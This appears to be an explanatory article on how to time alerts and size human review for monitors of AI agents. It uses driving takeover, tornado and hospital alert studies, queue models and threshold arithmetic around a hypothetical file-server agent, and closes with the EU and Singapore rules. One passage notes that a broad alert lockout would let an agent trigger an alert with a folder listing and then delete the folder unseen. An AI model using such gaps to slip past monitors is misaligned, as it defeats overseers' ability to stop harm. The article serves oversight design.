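| Stage | Driver taking over from a self-driving car | Nurse answering a bedside monitor | Reviewer of the file-server deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Looks up at the road, about 1 second | Hears the alarm and reaches the room, often several minutes | Sees the message, 60 seconds |
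| Understanding | Checks the road and mirrors | Examines the patient and the sensor | Reads the command and finds the folder's owner |
| Deciding | Chooses to brake or change lane | Chooses to treat, call a doctor or reset the monitor | Chooses to approve, stop or change the command |
| Acting | Completes the manoeuvre, several seconds | Gives a treatment, which may take hours to work | Has the server cut off access, 10 seconds |

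The nurse may lose the most time before reaching the patient. The driver is already at the wheel but needs room to finish the manoeuvre. The reviewer spends 90 of the 160 seconds understanding and deciding, so a louder alert would shorten only the 60 seconds it takes to notice it. Including the owner's name in the alert could save some of the 90 seconds.

### Five seconds or seven?

Some self-driving cars let the driver read or watch a film until the car reaches a situation it cannot handle and asks the driver to take over. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) tested how far in advance the car should make this request. In a BMW simulator, 32 BMW employees did a visual search task while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and needed no watching.

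After about 15 minutes, a tone and a symbol signalled the driver to take over. At the same moment, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing an accident in the lane. Half of the drivers had five seconds before they would reach it, and half had seven. The middle lane was free. The table gives averages for the 28 drivers whose results the researchers used.

| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
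| First steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration while braking or swerving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |

Drivers given two more seconds braked about one second later, which left them about one more second for the manoeuvre itself. In the five-second group, three drivers made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder, so a car in the blind spot could have led to a crash.

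Gold and colleagues conclude that drivers with less time react faster but generally worse. The evidence that they react worse is weak, because the difference in peak acceleration between the two groups was not statistically significant.

The difference was clearer between these drivers and a separate group who drove the same road by hand, without any warning. The manual drivers' peak acceleration averaged 2.9 m/s² with five seconds and 1.8 m/s² with seven. There were only 13 of them, but even those with five seconds handled the obstacle more gently than the distracted drivers did with seven. Knowing the situation helped more than two extra seconds did. A reviewer who has been following an agent's work probably has a similar advantage over one who first learns of it from the alert.

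### People use the time they have

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies. Drivers took over in 2.72 seconds on average, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a test that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

In studies that compared a longer lead time with a shorter one, drivers given the longer one took an average of 1.35 seconds more to take over. Holding a phone or tablet added about the same amount. Drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a review in which drivers without time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure.

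People partly choose how long they take to respond. Drivers with time to spare, for example, check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel. A company therefore can't tell how much time its reviewers need just by measuring how long they take. If reviewers given an hour take 20 minutes, they may not need that long. If reviewers given one minute all answer in time, a minute may still be too short for a good decision.

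Averages also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe lead time. The averages exclude drivers who never responded, and nearly all of the studies took place in simulators.

Slow responses matter on the file server too. Suppose response times follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 160 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, so that some responses are much slower than the median. With the original lead time of 210 seconds, the reviewer would be in time for 71% of harmful actions. This would rise to 90% with 300 seconds and to more than 99% with 600 seconds. The reviewer would therefore be in time for 19 more of every 100 harmful actions with the first extra 90 seconds, but only about ten more with the next five minutes.

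### How long a good takeover takes

More recent research examines how well drivers take over as well as how fast. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and compares the lead times that researchers recommended with drivers' response times. On average, drivers made their first deliberate move after 2.65 seconds, but the recommended lead time was six seconds longer. Those six seconds, more than two-thirds of the recommended time, allow drivers to carry out the manoeuvre and steady the car, and provide a margin for slower people.

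Even these recommendations may be too short. Nine studies in the review's table of examples tested several lead times. Six of them recommended the longest one they tested, so they can't show where extra time stops helping. Another study, which tested lead times from 3 to 60 seconds, concluded that 10 seconds was acceptable.

Liang and colleagues propose that the quality of a takeover first rises with lead time and then slowly falls. They have not measured this curve and recommend experiments to test it. They expect safety to stay high, so the fall would come mostly from inefficiency and annoyance. But they warn, citing a study by Huang and Pitts, that a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

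### When a correct alert looks false

A driver who looks up at a warning and sees a clear road cannot tell whether the warning is very early or mistaken. If the car then slows down in time, the driver may never learn that the warning was right. Similarly, a reviewer on the file server who is alerted at the first sign of trouble sees only a harmless folder listing and may close the alert. The reviewer would then remember a false alarm, even though the monitor's records could later show that the prediction was correct.

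Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002) compared early and late collision warnings in *Collision Warning Timing, Driver Distraction, and Driver Response to Imminent Rear-End Collisions in a High-Fidelity Driving Simulator*. Among distracted drivers, the early warning reduced collisions by about 81% compared with no warning, and the late one reduced them by half. The warnings helped because they led drivers to release the accelerator sooner, but they did not make drivers brake harder, so a later warning was less useful.

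*Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems* (Abe and Richardson, 2006) found that drivers trusted an alarm much less if it sounded after they had begun to brake. Drivers, like air traffic controllers, have little use for an alert about a problem they are already handling. How promptly the alarm sounded affected trust more than how much it improved their braking.

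So an alert can lose trust by coming before a problem is visible or after the person has already seen it. A driver can see the road, so the time between those two points is fairly short. The file server's reviewer usually sees only what the monitor displays, so an early alert there would be easier to believe if it included the later action the monitor predicted and the reason for the prediction.

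### Do longer tornado warnings save more lives?

Tornado warnings give people minutes rather than seconds to respond. In *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2008) examined American tornadoes from 1986 to 2002 and found that warnings reduced injuries, by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell as the lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but with longer lead times there were more deaths than with no warning.

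That last result depends on five deadly tornadoes, and the researchers do not consider it robust. In Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, Simmons points out that the largest storms stay on the ground longest and are the easiest to detect, so they nearly always get the longest lead times. These storms would kill more people however early the warning came, which could explain the result. He also worries that people given a long lead time might flee by car, where they are much more likely to die than at home, but he had only anecdotes to support this.

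*Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Death*, a student research project by Chatwin, Brooks and Klockow McClain, used newer records, from October 2007 to December 2023. Forecasters gave advance warning of 12,889 tornadoes, of which 298 killed someone. The typical lead time was about 18 minutes for the deadly tornadoes and 13 for the others. The researchers found no statistically significant link between lead time and the chance that a tornado was deadly.

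In these records, tornadoes with a warning were almost three times as likely to kill someone as those without (2.2% against 0.8%). The warnings are very unlikely to be the cause, because 93% of the deadly tornadoes with a warning were strong, and strong tornadoes are easier to predict. The comparison of lead times also puts strong and weak tornadoes together, so it can't show whether ten more minutes would have made people in the path of a given tornado safer.

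The benefit plausibly still levels off. A family with a basement can reach it in a minute or two and gains little from half an hour's warning, while a family that has to leave a mobile home and drive to a shelter may need most of that time. The records are stronger evidence that some warning helps than that the benefit levels off at any particular point, so the 15-minute figure is not safe to apply in another field.

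### Early enough to treat

A hospital alert must come early enough for treatment to work, but close enough to the emergency for staff to know what to do. Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues (2021), in *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices*, therefore count an alert as true only if it falls within a set period, such as a 12-hour nursing shift. That period must end early enough before the emergency to leave the minimum time a treatment needs. An alert that comes a week early or a few seconds before a cardiac arrest counts as false, even though the patient did get worse.

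They tried this on 3,410 intensive care patients in San Francisco, 283 of whom had an emergency such as a cardiac arrest. The monitor was a simple score based on vital signs, similar to NEWS2. When they considered only the 12 hours before an emergency, the detection rate fell by about 10% and precision rose by about 155%. Part of the gain in precision probably comes from counting false alerts only in random 12-hour periods, although patients without an emergency typically stayed nearly a week and had many more chances to set one off.

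An alert can arrive within the right period and still be useless if staff have already acted, as often happened with Epic's sepsis model. Alerts should be judged mainly by whether patients do better.

The best-known evidence on that question comes from TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) reports results from five hospitals, where the system monitored 590,736 patients. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before anyone had started antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of about 19%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

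Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it measures the clinicians' response, not the effect of having the system. The clinicians' behaviour also determined which group each patient was in. They may have confirmed alerts quickly for patients with typical symptoms, who are easier to treat, and slowly for patients whose other illnesses hid the infection. A well-staffed ward would also answer alerts sooner and give better care overall. The adjustment can remove only recorded differences. The study fits the idea that acting early saves lives, but it can't show how many lives the alert saved.

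A later randomised trial gives stronger evidence that sepsis alerts can help. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024), Arabi and colleagues switched on an alert in random order across 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. The alert used a simple score of breathing, blood pressure and alertness, not a learned model like TREWS. The trial compared an alert with no alert, so it doesn't show whether an earlier alert would have done better.

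Sometimes the person doesn't use the information in time, however early it comes. *Artificial Intelligence in Resuscitation* (Viderman, Abdildin and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of emergency calls in which a program recognised cardiac arrests better than the dispatchers did. When the program alerted the dispatchers, they did not recognise more arrests.

### How false alerts use up the lead time

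When alerts have to wait for a busy reviewer, the simplest queue model gives the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review:

mean wait plus review = 1 ÷ (reviews per hour − alerts per hour).

Take a reviewer who can clear 12 alerts an hour, or one every five minutes on average. The last column of the table shows how often the reviewer would finish within a lead time of 20 minutes, ignoring the time needed to intervene.

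| Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Mean wait plus review | Finished within 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 7 minutes | 95% |
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 86% |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 63% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 28% |

The reviewer can keep up with 11 alerts an hour, but most reviews finish too late. At that rate, the reviewer has hardly any slack, so a few slow reviews create a backlog that takes hours to clear.

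An earlier warning can therefore leave the reviewer with less time. Suppose a lower threshold adds eight minutes of lead time but raises the number of alerts from six to nine an hour. The average time an alert spends waiting and being reviewed grows by ten minutes, so the reviewer finishes, on average, two minutes closer to the harm than before.

The effect is large on the file server. If all 209 daily alerts at the lower threshold arrive within an eight-hour shift, 26 come in each hour, and a reviewer who needs 90 seconds for each can clear 40. The mean time for the wait and review together is then about 4 minutes 20 seconds. Noticing an alert and intervening take 70 of the 210 seconds of lead time, which leaves 140 for the wait and review. The reviewer would finish in time for 42% of the true alerts and would stop about 4 of the 9.5 harmful actions that the monitor detects each day. At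 the higher threshold, with 27 alerts a day, the reviewer would finish in time for 76% and would stop 5.3 of 7. The higher threshold therefore stops more harmful actions here even if the reviewer never loses trust in the alerts.

Waiting for better evidence can also shorten the queue, but the time saved may be less than the delay added. In the intensive care records, Gadhoumi and colleagues calculated the score every two hours from each patient's worst readings, instead of after every new measurement. False alerts fell from 0.19 to 0.08 per patient per hour, while the detection rate stayed around 80%. If one person who can clear 12 alerts an hour covered 50 such patients, the mean wait plus review would fall from 24 minutes to 7.5, counting only the false alerts. This would greatly reduce the staff's workload, but a patient who got worse just after one calculation would wait almost two hours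 for the next, so staff might not reach that patient any sooner.

### What the queue model leaves out

The model assumes one reviewer who handles alerts in order of arrival, without taking breaks or abandoning any. Review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average time from alert to completed review at 11 alerts an hour would fall from 60 minutes to about 33. The model also assumes the reviewer works at the same speed however long the queue is. Real people hurry, as the drivers with five seconds did, which shortens the queue but may lead to worse decisions.

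The riskiest assumption is that alerts arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Suppose 30 alerts come in during an eight-hour shift. If they arrive at random times, each takes about 7 minutes on average from arrival to completed review. If all 30 arrive at once, the average rises to 78 minutes and the last takes two and a half hours, even though the total review work is the same.

If a burst of alerts has a single cause, as in the Illinois break-in, a reviewer who recognises this can handle them together. But an unrelated agent may issue a harmful command during the burst, and a reviewer who takes the alerts in order will reach the alert for that command only after clearing all those ahead of it.

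## Setting the threshold and the review window together

The threshold affects how many alerts reach a reviewer, and the number of alerts affects how long each one waits. A designer who chooses the threshold first and the review window afterwards may find the window too short for the queue. A safer method is to compare several complete policies, each with its own alert time, threshold and review window, by how many harmful actions each would stop.

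### Working back from the harm

The work has five steps:

1. Find the point of no return, after which nobody can undo the harm.
2. Subtract the time a reviewer needs to notice the alert, review the action and intervene. This gives the latest useful moment for an alert.
3. Measure the detection rate and the false-positive rate at several alert times up to that moment.
4. Estimate how many alerts the reviewers can clear in an hour, and how often they decide correctly at that load.
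5. Work out the harm stopped and the cost of false alerts for each complete policy, and compare the totals.

In the first step, the designer needs the whole range of times, because an average can mislead. Suppose half of the harmful actions on a server become irreversible 5 minutes after the first sign, and the other half after 115 minutes. The average is an hour, but a response that takes 10 minutes is too slow for half of the actions. The designer may want a separate policy for the fast actions.

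For the third step, a team can replay the logs of past actions to see what data the monitor would have had at each moment. An alert should count as a detection only if it leaves enough time to act. Using intensive care records, Gadhoumi and colleagues raised the minimum lead time from zero to six hours in ten-minute steps, and the detection rate did not change significantly from its starting level of 87%. But they excluded patients whose stay was too short for the test, 38 of them at six hours. If each of those counts as a missed emergency, detection falls to roughly 74%, so requiring six hours' notice may miss more emergencies than the steady rate suggests.

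Most alerts for patients who had an emergency also came more than 13 hours before it. The score may therefore pick out patients who are very ill throughout their stay, whether or not an emergency is near. A monitor that gave every agent with wide permissions a high score would seem to warn just as early.

The fourth step depends on how the monitor handles repeated alerts. Some systems have a lockout, a period after each alert in which the same source cannot raise another. Gadhoumi and colleagues cite one study in which a lockout cut alerts by 55%, and another in which a 15-minute lockout cut them by 90%. On the file server, a lockout should cover only repeats about the same agent, folder and kind of action. If it covered everything an agent did, the agent could set off an alert by listing a folder, then delete the folder during the lockout without setting off another.

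Reviewers' time can be the largest running cost of an automated system. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate for a bank's customer-service agent. In that estimate, human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the costs that rise with use, and the language model's processing made up 20 to 25%. Pan expects the figures to differ elsewhere, but they are a reason to measure C, the cost of a false alert, instead of assuming it is small.

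### A threshold that allows for mistakes

The basic threshold of C ÷ (B + C), where B is the benefit of a timely response, assumes that the reviewer always responds correctly. Let r be the chance that a reviewer who gets to a harmful action in time decides to stop it. A true alert then gains rB on average, so an alert is worth sending if

p × r × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (rB + C).

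With B = 99 and C = 1, the threshold rises from 1% to 1.1% if r is 0.9, to 2% if r is 0.5 and to 9.2% if r is 0.1. (The formula leaves out the time a reviewer wastes on a true alert before making the wrong decision. That hardly matters when B is much larger than C.)

For a single alert, a fairly low threshold is justified even if the reviewer is careless. The larger problem is that r, the share of flagged harmful actions the reviewer stops, can fall as the number of alerts rises. Say a monitor flags 9 harmful actions a day and the reviewer stops 80% of them, or 7.2. A lower threshold flags 9.5, but the additional false alerts reduce r to 75%, so the reviewer stops only 7.1. The drop in r outweighs the extra detections because it applies to every flagged harmful action, not only the newly flagged ones.

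The formula cannot capture this because it holds r fixed and covers only one alert at a time. A designer has to estimate r separately for each policy and compare whole policies.

### Three policies compared

In this invented example, agents on the file server take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and alerts arrive at random around the clock. One reviewer is always on duty. Reviews take five minutes on average instead of 90 seconds, perhaps because the reviewer has to ask someone about each folder, so the reviewer can clear 12 alerts an hour. The harm develops more slowly than in the deletion example, so the designer has a real choice about when to send the alert.

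An early policy sends the alert at the first suspicious sign, a late policy waits for strong evidence, and a middle policy falls between them. The lead times exclude the time needed for notice and intervention.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time left for waiting and review | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Detection rate | 95% | 88% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
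| Chance of a correct decision, r | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In experiments where people could not easily check alerts, they took less care when more of the alerts were false. The values of r follow that pattern, but nobody has measured them for a job like this one.

The early policy has the same detection and false-positive rates as the file server's lower threshold, so it produces the same 209 alerts a day, 9.5 of them true. That is 8.7 alerts an hour. The reviewer can clear 12 an hour and so has 3.3 an hour to spare. In the simplest queue model, the share of alerts that the reviewer finishes within t hours is

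1 − e^(−(reviews per hour − alerts per hour) × t).

With 3.3 an hour to spare and one hour of lead time, the reviewer finishes 96% of alerts in time. The harmful actions stopped are then

9.5 detected × 0.96 in time × 0.5 decided correctly = 4.6 a day.

The same calculation for all three policies gives:

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 209 | 39 | 18 |
| Alerts an hour | 8.7 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
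| Precision | 4.5% | 23% | 44% |
| Share of reviews finished in time | 96% | 99% | 85% |
| Harmful actions stopped a day | 4.6 | 7.0 | 6.1 |

The middle policy stops the largest number of harmful actions. The late policy has the most attentive reviewer and almost no queue, but some reviews take longer than the ten minutes available. The early policy detects the largest number of harmful actions and leaves plenty of time for review, but the reviewer approves half of the ones they reach.

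This ranking depends heavily on r. The early policy overtakes the middle policy once r exceeds about 0.77. If the reviewer decided correctly 90% of the time under the early policy, that policy would stop 8.2 harmful actions a day and beat both of the others. Two people who agree on every other number in the example could therefore choose different policies because they disagree about whether reviewers stay careful through 200 false alerts a day or give up.

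The policy that stops the most harm is not necessarily the best, because it may also raise more false alerts. With r at 0.9, the early policy stops 1.2 more harmful actions a day than the middle one but adds 170 false alerts, so it is better only if B is more than about 138 times C. The middle policy stops 0.9 more harmful actions a day than the late one and adds 20 false alerts, so it is better than the late one if B is more than about 22 times C.

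The early policy is also the most sensitive to when the actions take place. If they all took place in an eight-hour working day, this policy would produce 26 alerts an hour for a reviewer who can clear 12, and the queue would grow until the end of the shift. The middle policy would still stop 6.8 harmful actions a day, and the late one 5.8.

### What an automatic hold changes

If the monitor holds each flagged action until the reviewer decides, every review finishes in time. The late policy gains the most, going from 6.1 harmful actions stopped to 7.2. The middle policy stays at 7.0 and the early policy reaches only 4.8, because a hold gives the reviewer more time but does not make them more careful. If the extra time did lead to better decisions, all three policies would stop more harmful actions.

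The late policy also disrupts the agents least. It holds ten harmless actions a day for an average of about five minutes each, less than an hour of waiting in total. The early policy holds 200 for an average of 18 minutes each, which adds up to 61 hours a day across all the agents.

With a hold in place, the designer can fit the review window to the queue. Under the late policy, the reviewer finishes 99% of reviews within 25 minutes of the alert. Under the early policy, the window would have to be 84 minutes to cover the same share. If the designer chooses the late policy with a 25-minute window and the default is refusal, the system refuses about one harmless action every ten days because nobody answered in time. If the default is approval, it lets through about one harmful action every 12 or 13 days for the same reason.

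A less disruptive design lets the agent continue during the review and stops it only if the reviewer has not answered by the end of the window. Under the late policy with a ten-minute window, the reviewer would answer 85% of alerts in time, and the system would automatically stop the actions that triggered the rest. Together they would stop about 7.3 harmful actions a day and interrupt only 1.5 harmless ones because the reviewer had not answered. This design works only if the monitor can predict when an action will become irreversible. If an agent might delete a folder at any moment, the system has to pause it as soon as the alert is sent.

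### Checking a live system

A policy that looked best in theory can do badly in practice, so the company has to keep measuring it. The most important figure is the share of all harmful actions that someone stopped in time. To calculate it, the company needs a record of when the first sign appeared, when the alert went out, when the reviewer opened it and decided, when the intervention took effect, and when the harm occurred or would have occurred.

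Harmful actions that never triggered an alert are hard to find. Under the middle policy, there would be about 1.2 a day among 9,961 unflagged actions, or one in 8,300. Finding them by reading a random sample would take far too long. The company can instead check actions that scored just below the threshold and look for signs of damage elsewhere, such as requests to restore a folder from backup. Both methods leave some misses uncounted, so the true detection rate is probably lower than the measured one.

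The load on reviewers is easier to measure. The log should record the number of alerts per reviewer-hour, both on average and during the busiest hours, and how many alerts were still awaiting review when the action reached the point of no return.

A company can measure r directly with seeded test cases, which are harmless actions made to look harmful. The reviewer knows that some alerts are tests but not which ones. Approving a test must do no damage, as in Anthropic's experiment. A test placed directly in the reviewer's queue measures only the reviewer. To measure the monitor and the reviewer together, the company can have a test agent issue the command on a copy of the server.

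Seeded tests take a long time to measure r precisely. Two a day would give 100 results in 50 days. If reviewers stopped 80 of the 100, a standard 95% interval for r would run from about 0.71 to 0.87. A company using the early policy still couldn't tell whether r was above 0.77, the point at which that policy overtakes the middle one. Measuring r to within 0.03 would take almost 700 tests, or nearly a year at that rate.

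Adding more tests would give a quicker answer but would also change the reviewers' job. Reviewers who see harmful-looking commands more often get more practice and have more reason to stay alert, so r would probably rise. If the company then stopped the tests, it could not assume that r would stay at the measured level. Tests that are easier to recognise than real harmful actions would also make r look too high.

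The time spent on each review helps explain the failures. If reviewers approved the test commands within a few seconds, they probably didn't read them. If they spent two minutes on each command and still approved it, they need better information or training, and telling them to slow down would achieve little. It's important to compare times across similar alerts, because an experienced reviewer can safely dismiss a familiar clean-up job in seconds.

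### Why a high approval rate proves nothing by itself

When nearly every alert is false, a good reviewer approves nearly everything. Under the early policy, a perfect reviewer would approve 95.5% of flagged actions. A reviewer who missed half of the harmful actions but never stopped a harmless one would approve 97.7%. The two rates are close, although the perfect reviewer would stop twice as many harmful actions.

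Approving alerts at the expected rate doesn't show that a reviewer is careful, because the rate doesn't measure whether the decisions were correct. A reviewer who rejected 4.5% of alerts at random would also approve 95.5%, and would stop fewer than one harmful action every two days.

A high approval rate is more informative when precision is high. Under the late policy, 44% of alerts are true, so a careful reviewer would approve only about 56%. If reviewers approved 98%, they would be missing most of the harmful actions, or the monitor's precision would have fallen sharply. Either would call for an investigation.

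The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital development agency, IMDA, recommends that organisations track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action. According to the framework, a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and short response times may be a sign of over-trust or fatigue. Both are reasonable grounds for a closer look. The framework also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's, but a reviewer who rejects far more actions than their colleagues could be the only one who reads them before deciding.

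Pan points out in The Business Times that a checkpoint may still be needed for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene. He wants banks to collect evidence on whether human review catches serious problems, changes what the agent does, or only adds delay. Counting rejections would not be enough, because a bank also has to find out which of them were correct.

### When the base rate changes

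A threshold that suits one month can be wrong the next. Suppose a new version of the agent makes fewer mistakes, and harmful actions fall from 10 a day to 2. The middle policy still detects 88% of them and still flags 0.3% of harmless actions, but only 1.8 of its 32 daily alerts are now true, so precision falls from 23% to 5.5%. A company that watched only the detection rate and the false-positive rate would miss this drop.

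If the monitor reports a probability of harm, that figure also needs correcting. The odds of harm, which are p ÷ (1 − p), change in proportion to the odds in the whole population of actions:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds).

An action the monitor rated at 20% before the change had odds of 0.25. Harm is now one-fifth as common, so the odds are about 0.05 and the probability is 4.8%. If B, C and r stay the same, so does the break-even probability, but an action needs a higher raw score to reach it. This correction assumes the remaining harmful actions look like the old ones. If the new agent makes different kinds of mistakes, the company has to measure detection and false positives again.

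A growing workload can overload the reviewer even if the base rate stays constant. If the agents took 20,000 actions a day, the early policy would send 17 alerts an hour to a reviewer who can clear 12. The middle policy would send about three. Someone who tested the early policy at 10,000 actions a day would not have seen the problem, because the reviewer was busy less than three-quarters of the time.

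IMDA recommends that organisations decide in advance which events will trigger a review of an agent system, such as a model update, a modified tool, a move into a new kind of work or a drop in performance. A large change in the number of actions or in precision would also be a reason to review the threshold. Retuning it after every bad day would be a mistake, because ten harmful actions a day is an average and the daily number will vary by chance.

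### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has an article on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, the article applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as certain biometric identification systems. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that tidies a company's file server.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, through measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state, which matters when an agent is halfway through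 moving a database.

The article sets no minimum review time, no maximum number of alerts and no required lead time. Its only number concerns remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. If each person independently caught 80% of wrong matches, the pair would catch 96%. But two people looking at the same misleading picture may well make the same mistake, so the real gain could be much smaller.

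It is less clear whether a company could comply by giving one reviewer a stop button and 209 alerts a day. The reviewer could intervene in the way the article describes, but a regulator could reasonably argue that someone who approves half of the harmful actions is not overseeing the system effectively.

These duties do not apply yet. Amendments postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

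Singapore's framework is more detailed about agents, but it is guidance, not law. IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside the scope of its work. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. Reviewers can look at lower-priority alerts at a scheduled time, while a higher-priority alert may require the agent to stop until someone has assessed it. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

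That amounts to a graded system with holds, much like the designs described earlier. But the framework's advice on human oversight and monitoring is that organisations should set their own alert thresholds, and it gives no figures for how quickly a reviewer should answer, how long a hold may last or how many alerts one person can handle.

One of the framework's case studies shows how a company can limit the number of requests. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy must ask again. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, which could shorten each review. The case study reports no results for harm or review time.

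Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published a separate proposal in July 2026, called SAFR, for checking agents' actions before they run. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* reports that under SAFR some actions go ahead automatically, some go ahead but are flagged for later review, and others are paused. SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), so banks have no duty to follow it.

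International guidance for banks also leaves the details to each firm. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, issued final recommendations in October 2026. They call for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get human approval, according to The AZB's *FSB Calls for Stronger Human Oversight of Agentic AI in Financial Sector*.

More precise requirements could come from technical standards. When the European Commission proposed the amendments to the AI Act, it listed the lack of harmonised standards for high-risk systems among the obstacles to applying the law. The process industries already have a target of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes. The middle policy would meet that target easily, since it averages one alert every 37 minutes, but the early policy would not, since it averages one every seven minutes.
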